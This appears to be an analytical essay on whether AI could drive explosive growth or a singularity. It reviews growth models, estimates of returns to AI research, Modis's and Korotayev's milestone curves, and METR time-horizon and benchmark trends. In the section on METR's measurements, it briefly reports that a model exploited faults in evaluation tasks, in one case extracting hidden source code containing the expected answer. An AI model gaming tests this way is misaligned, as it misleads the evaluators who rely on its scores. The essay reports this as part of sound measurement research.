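In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic growth model with random shocks to world output over the last twelve thousand years. The model's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, though Roodman did not expect that to happen. The date is close to Kurzweil's 2045 and Johansen and Sornette's 2052, but it does not independently confirm them, because the output estimates for most of history are largely population estimates.

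Like von Foerster's fit, Roodman's cannot show whether the feedback from output to population and ideas will return now that falling birth rates have broken it. It is evidence of how fast growth accelerates when output can be turned into researchers, which AI might make possible again.

### If AI could do all the work

Tom Davidson examined this possibility for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate, and concluded that it was plausible by 2100 if AI could replace human workers widely enough. Thorstad notes that both Davidson and Roodman built diminishing research productivity into their models.

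A simple model shows how growth can explode despite steeply diminishing returns. Suppose that machines do all the work, so output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines. If society spends fixed shares of output on new machines and on research, and λ = 1, the ideas production function makes A grow in line with K^r. New machines then arrive at the rate

dK/dt = constant × K^(1 + r).

This growth is hyperbolic for any r above zero. Even at r = 0.32, the value for the American economy, each doubling takes only 80 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 20 years, infinitely many doublings would fit into a century.

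The condition is much weaker than the one for software alone, because here output funds more machines as well as better ideas. But the machines must be able to do everything, including mining, building and caring for the sick. The fixed supply of land and natural resources would also slow the loop. If they account for a share β of production, r has to exceed β.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed the wider debate and identified three reasons why AI might raise economic growth about tenfold. First, society could invest in more AI workers, which would restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas. Second, the AI workforce could grow far faster than any human population. Third, automating many jobs in a short time would itself greatly increase output.

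Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, and slow adoption, and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. For example, a law that slows automation in one country may give others an advantage, but regulation could prevent an explosion if the major economies all restricted AI. Erdil and Besiroglu could not dismiss this possibility, or that physical bottlenecks would hold back production. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. This seems fair, because the models show what would follow from complete automation but not whether it will happen.

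### Returns to software research

A software explosion could come earlier than one in the whole economy, because it would not have to wait for new factories. But it would need an r above 1, and researchers have tried to measure r from the history of software.

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually detailed development records. This is slightly too low for an explosion. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, but had wide margins of error.

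In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence for AI in particular and thought that r was probably above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the lower end, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the upper end, 0.6 times as long. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

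These estimates are uncertain partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually credit better algorithms with any improvement that extra computing power does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of yearly progress ranging from 1.5 times for small models to ten times for the whole process of building leading ones. With research effort tripling every year, that range alone would put r between 0.4 and 2.1.

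Past values of r also reflect growth in both researchers and computers. If automation multiplied only the researchers, the returns could be much lower.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. According to one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10 percent into final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers.

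The dispute is again about the elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and computing power. More or better thinking might replace some computing if it helps researchers choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or find errors before wasting a training run. Otherwise, the supply of chips will limit progress, however many AI researchers there are.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on leading AI companies. Labour appeared to replace it quite easily when they treated computing power simply as a quantity, but hardly at all when they allowed for the growing size of the models on which companies experiment. The data cannot show which version is right, so the results support neither side. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies would randomly give teams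 more researchers or more computers. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and propose surveying research managers as a cheap alternative.

Computing power could also limit progress in a second way, if better algorithms work only on larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

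C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. After that, a brilliant new algorithm has no effect until somebody builds a bigger computer.

The same economists offer a less pessimistic explanation. Companies were rapidly buying more computers, so they mainly had reason to look for algorithms that suited large ones. Human or artificial researchers with a fixed stock of computers might look for other algorithms and find them. Nobody has yet tested this at the scale of the leading companies, so it remains a serious possibility that a software-only loop would soon stall.

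More computers could relieve both bottlenecks, and the world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months. But adding computers takes factories, electricity and money. An explosion that needed more computers would probably be slower than one in software alone, and easier to observe and interrupt.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback loop was. Cunningham works at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. He and a colleague wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration after five years of rapid progress (METR, 2026).

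They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computers. In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

If the product is above 1, the loop can sustain its own acceleration. The first number is the r from the earlier calculations. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1.

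They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. Judging from past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the loop going at r = 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

The available evidence falls short of this threshold. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues used early 2025 as the baseline, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. The index had risen 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop had a little under 60 percent of the required strength. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly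 twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

They point out that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also depends on computers, so a fourfold gain for staff would mean a smaller gain for research. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the latest return would already be at the threshold.

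The conclusion also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and shows how the threshold changes.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

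With the highest estimate, published by Anson Ho in February 2026, the threshold falls below the observed 9 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. The result favours the view that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but the margin is within the uncertainty in the data. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say that the loop seems to be getting stronger, which agrees with the laboratories' measurements of AI-led research. They also left out the slower loop in which AI companies' revenue pays for more computers.

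The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides evidence the other way. In the contest, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, The Decoder's report on a METR study, puts the cost of each further 1 percent gain by humans at about $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Six AI models worked on the same task with up to $10,000 each. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

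Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to robots that can pick only the low-hanging apples. More spending soon stops helping because the remaining apples are out of reach. But a better model may reach higher, so the result applies more to buying more research from the same model than to replacing it with the next one. The contest was also a hard starting point because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

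A loop could also accelerate for a while and then stop. For example, if training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, the computing needed for training can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely, because AI helps much more with some parts of research than with others.

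They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a program run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Automated researchers may improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics. That could speed up AI research without similarly speeding up medicine, manufacturing or economic growth. Progress on narrow tasks might eventually spread to broader ones, for instance if an AI system discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

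## How the milestone forecasts have turned out, 2018 to 2026

Many of the dates forecast from Modis's list of 28 milestones have now passed. His exponential curve predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while his logistic curve predicted the first in 2033. He identified no new milestone until 2025, when he decided that AI had become one in 2023.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018), a Moscow scholar who models world history mathematically, fitted a new curve to the list. He used the 27 milestones that Kurzweil had printed, which leave out the Big Bang. Dividing one by each gap gives the number of milestones per year, a step that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had taken with his own list in 2003. The best fit was

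rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year. Two centuries before 2029 the formula gives about one milestone per century, and two millennia before, about one per millennium. Its R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.999. Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, although a few pages after the chart he drew a hyperbola to explain what a mathematical singularity is.

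On this curve, each gap takes up 1/2.054, or 49 percent, of the time left before the end date. Modis's exponential implied 53 percent, equivalent to a constant of about 1.9 instead of 2.054. The gaps therefore shrink at nearly the same rate in both fits, but one fit ends in 2021 and the other in 2029.

Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources, as Panov drew mostly on Russian publications. Only one event has the same name and date on both lists. Yet Korotayev found that Panov's list fits the curve 1.886/(2027 − t), with an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev had strong doubts about how Panov and Modis chose and dated their events, but this agreement persuaded him to take the lists seriously.

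The agreement shows that neither author copied the other. But both could still remember recent events better than older ones, which would give their lists the same shape.

### Why so high an R² is weak evidence

The gaps in the list run from 6 billion years down to 45 years, a range of about eight powers of ten. Individual gaps take up between 34 and 75 percent of the time left, so the formula is typically wrong by about 20 percent. R² is still 0.999 because errors of that size barely affect it over so wide a range.

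Almost any list of this kind would fit about as well. Each gap ends before the present, so it can't be longer than the age of the event that begins it. Suppose each event is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, with the ratio chosen at random. Each gap is then between a third and three-quarters of the age of the event that begins it, and R² over the same range of time is about 0.998.

R² is also weak evidence for any particular end date. With the same 27 milestones, it is 0.9988 instead of 0.9989 for an end date of 2045, and still about 0.998 for 2100. Only the last few milestones are recent enough for a difference of several decades to matter.

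Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, recognised the problem in another series, the phases of the universe after the Big Bang. The fit had an R² of 0.999996, and he wrote that "this type of correlation follows from the type of data" and from the definition of the rate. When each event comes much later than the one before, the gap between them is almost equal to the time since the Big Bang, so the formula holds whatever the events are. Plotting the events by number instead lowered R² to 0.97. He repeated his results for the Modis and Panov lists without applying this warning, although they have the same problem in a milder form because their events are closer together.

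Korotayev also collected earlier attempts to calculate an end date. The historian Henry Adams made one in 1909, and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko made another in 2001.

| Author | Basis | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Grinchenko, 2001 | Milestones of evolution | 1981 |
| Modis, 2002 | 28 milestones | about 2021 |
| Panov, 2003 | 20 biospheric revolutions | 2004 |
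| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's list, as Kurzweil printed it | 2029 |

Panov's and Korotayev's methods give end dates 23 years apart for the same list. Apart from Adams's second answer, every date in the table lies within 30 years of when the data were compiled, as one would expect if Kelly was right that such singularities move with the observer. Testing Kelly's objection requires a calculation from an earlier century. Adams's comes closest, and one of his two answers fell only twelve years after he made it, but a single case with two answers can't settle whether Kelly was right.

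### The end date as the start of a slowdown

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows for a long time, and does not expect technology to explode that year. His main reason is world population, which followed von Foerster's hyperbola towards 2026 but turned away from it in the early 1970s. He argues that the milestones have likewise begun to slow some decades before their end date, and cites Huebner and Modis as part of his evidence. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* makes the same comparison with population.

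Other students of Big History, which treats everything since the Big Bang as one story, interpret the curve differently. Akop Nazaretyan treated the point where the curve becomes vertical as a real event and expected it around the middle of this century. David LePoire also expects a slowdown, but points out that half the discoveries are still to come at the midpoint of an S-curve. He counts three great phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation) and infers that there could be three more.

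Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin that link population growth to the milestones, which would make the comparison between them more than an analogy. In human history, the population grew about 2.8-fold from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. This agrees with Kremer's idea that more people make more inventions.

It is unclear what the link implies now that population growth has slowed. If every 2.8-fold rise in population brings one milestone, the first milestone after 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, was due at 7 billion, in 2011. The next would need almost 20 billion people, and the UN expects a peak of about 10 billion, so it would never come. But if the number of milestones per year depends on how many people are alive, milestones should keep coming faster until the population peaks in the 2080s. Korotayev's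 slowdown follows only from the first rule, and the record before 1970 can't show which rule is right, because the two are equivalent as long as the population grows hyperbolically.

### The missing milestones

Modis updated his forecasts several times before he accepted AI. In January 2020 he noted that none of the three milestones expected by then from the exponential curve had appeared. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a Singularity "is not called for". Two years later he raised the number of missing milestones to five. He saw many small advances in the previous 25 years but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

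The table compares several forecasts that start from the Internet milestone of 1995. The second row applies Korotayev's formula literally, which he did not do, and the third repeats the last gap that Modis measured.

| Curve | Next milestones | Expected by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 | infinitely many |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 | four |
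| Constant gap of 45 years | 2040 | none |
| Modis's logistic | 2033, 2078 | none |

The exponential forecast has clearly failed on the dates Modis gave it, because even a generous count falls short of the milestones it required by 2022. It would be harder to reject if its end date were 20 years later, which his margin of error allows.

His count of zero is less secure, because he was the only judge. Someone else might have accepted the smartphone, which spread after 2007, or the gene-editing method CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012. Both are close to dates on the exponential curve. A period without milestones is also poor evidence for the logistic curve in particular, since a steady rate of one every 45 years would have produced none either.

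### Complexity as the rate of change of entropy

In the 2022 update, Modis also gave a physical reason why change should slow down. Entropy measures a system's disorder, or how much information a full description of the system contains, and by the second law of thermodynamics it cannot fall in a closed system. He defines complexity as how hard the system is to describe at a given moment, ignoring random detail.

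His example is a cup of coffee with cream. At first the cream sits on top, and the cup is both orderly and easy to describe. Once the two have mixed completely, entropy is at its highest, but the cup is again easy to describe. Complexity is highest in between, when the cream forms swirls. Modis reasons that entropy follows an S-curve and grows fastest around the middle, just when complexity peaks, so he proposes the definition

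C = dS/dt,

where C is complexity and S is entropy. The changes at his milestones follow a bell curve and their running total follows an S-curve. He identifies the bell curve with complexity and the total with something akin to entropy, and concludes that complexity is about to decline.

The second law of thermodynamics does not support the S-curve, because it requires only that entropy not fall and doesn't determine when entropy grows fastest. If cream spreads through unstirred coffee by diffusion alone, entropy grows fastest at the beginning, when the boundary between them is sharp. Modis's formula would then give the highest complexity to the simplest state of the cup.

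Human society is not a closed system either, because the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat. Modis acknowledges this and cites the physicist Walter Grandy, who argues that the rate of change of entropy governs what happens in open systems. Grandy's argument, even if correct, doesn't make that rate follow a bell curve. Modis later conceded that his equation can't hold in general, since it gives zero complexity to any system in equilibrium.

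A more serious problem with the argument is that Modis confuses a stock with a flow. In his formula ΔC = I/ΔT, ΔC is the amount of complexity each milestone adds. The bell curve therefore shows additions to complexity (a flow), and complexity itself is their running total (a stock). Gaps between milestones are always positive, so the additions are too, and complexity can only keep rising, though more slowly after the peak. Modis gets a decline by treating the additions as if they were complexity itself.

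Even a sound version of the argument would not give a date. Modis finds rough support in the fact that the Sun is near the middle of its life, but the midpoint of a ten-billion-year process can't single out one century. His later example, a die thrown until it wears into a ball, doesn't give a date either. The die's complexity rises when its rounded corners create a seventh way to land, then falls as it becomes a ball. We can tell how far along the die is because we know its final shape, but we don't know the final state of society.

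### AI becomes a milestone

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, the transistor and the printing press. Its date of 2023 is 28 years after the Internet. The logistic curve had forecast a gap of 38 years and the exponential about 14, so the logistic was closer, missing by ten years rather than fourteen. The logistic also did not predict the rush of further milestones that the exponential did.

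In 2022 Modis suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, along with a human mission to Mars. Three years later he considered AI, together with big data and social media, enough for the milestone. He moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to his suggestions for the next one.

Modis's treatment of social media weakens his new defence against the worry about fading memory. He now argues that people recognise most great milestones at once, as they did with the Internet and AI, so recent ones are unlikely to be missing from his list. But in 2012 he doubted whether anyone would remember Facebook, and in 2022 he declared that no milestone had appeared, although social media had been a mass phenomenon for a decade.

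Modis also compares his forecast of 2033 with those of scholars who relied on intuition, and lists Kurzweil as having expected AI by 2029. Kurzweil's forecast was closer to the date Modis himself gives for AI. The comparison is loose, because Kurzweil meant a machine that can pass for a person, but it doesn't favor the milestone method.

### The new data and the new fit

The 2025 list covers only human history, from the use of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, and groups 128 events into 14 milestones. Modis kept only three of the thirteen lists he had used earlier (Sagan's, Boyer's and his own) because most of the others stopped before the twentieth century. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions.

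Modis took another 25 events from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. A language model is trained on histories and reference works that people read, so its list is hardly independent and probably reflects what writers already consider important. The list may strongly influence the data for the last hundred years, which most of the older lists barely covered.

Modis fitted the logistic life cycle to thirteen points, because the AI milestone can't be assigned a value until the next milestone arrives. The table shows the most recent milestones, each dated by the average date of the events in its cluster.

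| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Change (1/gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| 10. Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| 11. Modern physics, electricity, car | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| 13. Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 14. AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 29 (forecast) | 0.035 (forecast) |

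The fitted curve peaks at position 13.75, between the Internet and AI, and has an R² of 0.985. It puts the next milestone in 2052 and the one after in 2092. A second fit, to the 56 events that appeared at least twice in the data, peaks at 13.71 and puts those milestones in 2050 and 2085.

Modis points out that the forecasts depend mainly on the last six milestones, because the earlier ones follow an exponential. He means this as reassurance that forgotten events in the distant past can't have distorted the result. But it also means the fit's three constants depend largely on about six points rather than on 128 events.

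The 2002 article compared the logistic with an exponential, as did the 2020 and 2022 updates, but the 2025 article reports no exponential fit to the new data. A simple exponential that weights all thirteen points equally reaches an R² of about 0.98 with one constant fewer than the logistic. It grows 1.6-fold per milestone, puts the next milestone around 2040 and becomes infinite around 2067. R² therefore does little to distinguish a curve that has just peaked from one still heading for a singularity.

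The logistic does have one advantage over this exponential, which fits the early milestones badly. An exponential steep enough to fit the whole record on a logarithmic scale would have put AI about 13 years after the Internet, less than half the actual gap. From the Renaissance to modern physics, each gap was less than half as long as the one before, and since then the gaps have shrunk by much less. The acceleration in Modis's data has weakened, but every gap is still shorter than the one before, so the record contains no decline and the falling side of the bell curve comes entirely from the formula.

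### A peak that moves with the present

In 2002 Modis placed the peak of change at about 1990. On his new list the peak falls at position 13.75, three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, which corresponds to about 2016. His estimate of the peak moved 26 years later in the 23 years between the two articles. Modis nevertheless believes his old conclusion that "we are sitting on top of the world" has been reinforced.

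This could easily happen again. When each gap is shorter than the last, a bell curve fitted to the data has to peak near the latest point or after it. A forecaster who refits the curve after each milestone will always find the peak near his own time and expect the decline to begin soon.

The model predicts that no milestone will follow AI before roughly 2049, because the fitted curve, even at its peak, allows no gap shorter than about 26 years. A milestone in 2035 would bring more than twice the greatest change the curve permits. For this to be a real test, Modis would have to say beforehand what counts as a milestone and how early one would have to come to refute the curve, and he has done neither. He gives no margin of error for 2050 or 2052, and when AI came ten years early, he treated it as a reason to adjust the curve.

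The dating of milestones leaves more room for adjustment. Modis says he dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact, not to the discovery itself. Yet he places the structure of DNA, which Watson and Crick described in 1953, in the cluster dated to about 1951, long before it had much effect outside biology. A critic who dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would place it only 17 years after the Internet, close to the exponential forecast.

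If no milestone occurs by 2050, that would also be weak evidence, because the logistic could still fit with a somewhat later date, and so could many other curves that slow down.

### Modis's position in 2026

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) repeats the second fit from the previous year. Modis now places AI at the end of the maximum and expects it to have more impact than the Internet did. The next cluster, around 2050, would add less than AI and mark the start of diminishing returns.

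The forecast is the same, but Modis is less certain of it. In 2025 he wrote that the complexity curve had passed its peak and was about to fall. In the new article, published fourteen years after his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he writes that complexity "may be" at a peak and calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" instead of a precise measure. He also leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

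Both recent articles also include an argument based on population. Modis fits an S-curve to world population since 1950, in which the population's yearly increase peaks in 1997. The complexity curve follows the same shape 23 to 25 years later, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He infers that slower population growth will lead to slower change a generation later, but admits that the match doesn't prove causation.

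The ideas production function gives this some support when φ is below 1 and all researchers are human. But that argument concerns the percentage growth rate of the population, which peaked in the 1960s. A 25-year delay would put the peak of change around 1990, where Modis originally placed it, rather than in the 2010s or 2020s.

Modis still advises society to "flatten" the curve by slowing down, and he sees early signs of this in minimalism, slow living and the degrowth movement. In 2025 he argued that a slower rise would lead to a higher eventual total, because he and Debecker had found that logistic curves with lower growth rates tend to have higher ceilings. But a correlation between two constants of fitted curves doesn't show that slowing a process would raise its ceiling.

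## Exponential or S-curve in measured AI progress, 2019 to 2026

Modis has had only two milestones to work with since 1990, the Internet and AI. People who measure AI have far more data, because companies release new systems every few weeks and researchers can give each one the same tests. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion now rest largely on these measurements, so the question of whether an apparent exponential is the start of an S-curve applies to them too. Measured growth sped up in 2024 and, as of November 2026, had not levelled off on tasks that a computer can check. But the measurements are so imprecise that growth could pass the midpoint of an S-curve before anybody noticed.

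### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time skilled humans take to do it. To estimate this, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt tasks such as writing a piece of code or training a small AI model, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI systems then attempt each task without help, usually six times, and a program scores the results.

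For each system, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects how capable the system is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

t = 2^(α/β).

This is a logistic curve, but it describes one system's results across tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence about whether progress over the years follows an S-curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit does not use release dates. The method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

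A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A system with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

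### Doubling times and the 16-hour limit

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
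|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper. But with either set, growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run trend.

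A doubling time that keeps shrinking would suggest hyperbolic growth. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. A single increase in the growth rate, around the time a new kind of model appeared, would also explain the table.

The January tasks are too short for the newest systems. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Once a system solves nearly every task, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the measured horizon depends on a handful of tasks, some of whose lengths are estimates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

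METR (2026) ran into another problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores such runs.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs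 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was good.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, tested whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it, then compared that with the time people took. Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

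The shape of the trend depends partly on how difficulty rises with task length. If difficulty hardly rises over some range of lengths, a small improvement lets a system complete tasks across the whole range, and progress appears to accelerate. If difficulty rises steeply, progress appears to level off. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than today's, so a future bend in METR's chart could come from the tasks rather than from a change in AI progress.

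Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a plain ability score for each system, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. The steady rise is therefore not an artefact of the conversion, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, without using human time. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each system's capability from the systems' results. The index can therefore compare systems that took different tests, and its scale has no upper limit. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150.

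Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It advises caution about the data from before 2023, so the size of the acceleration is less certain than the later rate. Epoch AI also calculated that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year.

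A straight line on this index is consistent with an exponential on METR's chart, because steady gains in points mean exponential growth in the odds of success, as with Elo points in chess.

The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This resembles Kurzweil's account of one technology taking over from another, and there was no sign of the lull that Modis expected between S-curves. But the slower progress of models without reasoning is weak evidence that the older technology had reached its limit, because companies had moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

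### When a test runs out

Scores in percent have to level off as they near 100, however fast the systems improve. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best model solved about 2 percent when the test came out in late 2023. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, so the score can rise by at most another 6.1 points.

Suppose that ability rose steadily throughout, with the odds of solving a problem growing by the same factor every year. The odds went from about 1:49 to about 15:1 in two and a half years, or roughly 14-fold a year. At that pace, the score would have risen by 42 percentage points in the last year and would rise by less than 6 in the next. An S-curve would fit these scores very well, with a midpoint in the recent past, but it would level off only because a percentage can't exceed 100.

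AI systems also reach the top of tests faster than they used to. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best model scored less than 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that this result relied on supporting software designed for OpenAI's model, and that the score was 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software. The foundation also warned that its closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. A system can therefore reach the top of a test while its abilities outside the test remain limited, or keep improving after the test can no longer measure the improvement.

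New tests have the opposite bias, because their designers choose problems that current systems fail. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a test covering chip design, law, biology and other valuable fields. The best model scores 12 percent on it, which is not evidence of slow progress, just as the 93.9 percent is not evidence of a ceiling.

Progress may also show up as lower cost. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It scored only 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, but at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

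### S-curves fitted to AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied a version of Modis's method to AI. They fitted a sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The waves have midpoints in about 1957, 1993 and 2024, and the last fades between 2035 and 2040. They concluded that the Singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a fourth wave.

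Their data count systems without measuring capability, so a very capable model adds as much as a minor one. The forecast is also less pessimistic than it sounds. The total would roughly double between 2023 and 2040, so even with growth slowing, those years would produce about as many notable systems as the previous seventy.

The third wave's midpoint, 2024, also falls after the last year of data, so the data cover only the rising half of the wave. The formula supplies the falling half, as it does for Modis's latest peak. The curve has ten adjustable constants and reaches an R² of 0.9996. But Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, the type of rippled curve with a singular date that Johansen and Sornette had used, and it reached 0.9995. The two curves also got almost the same score, 168.6 and 168.9, on a measure that penalises extra constants. The counts therefore fit a curve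 that heads for a singularity about as well as they fit a wave that is about to fade.

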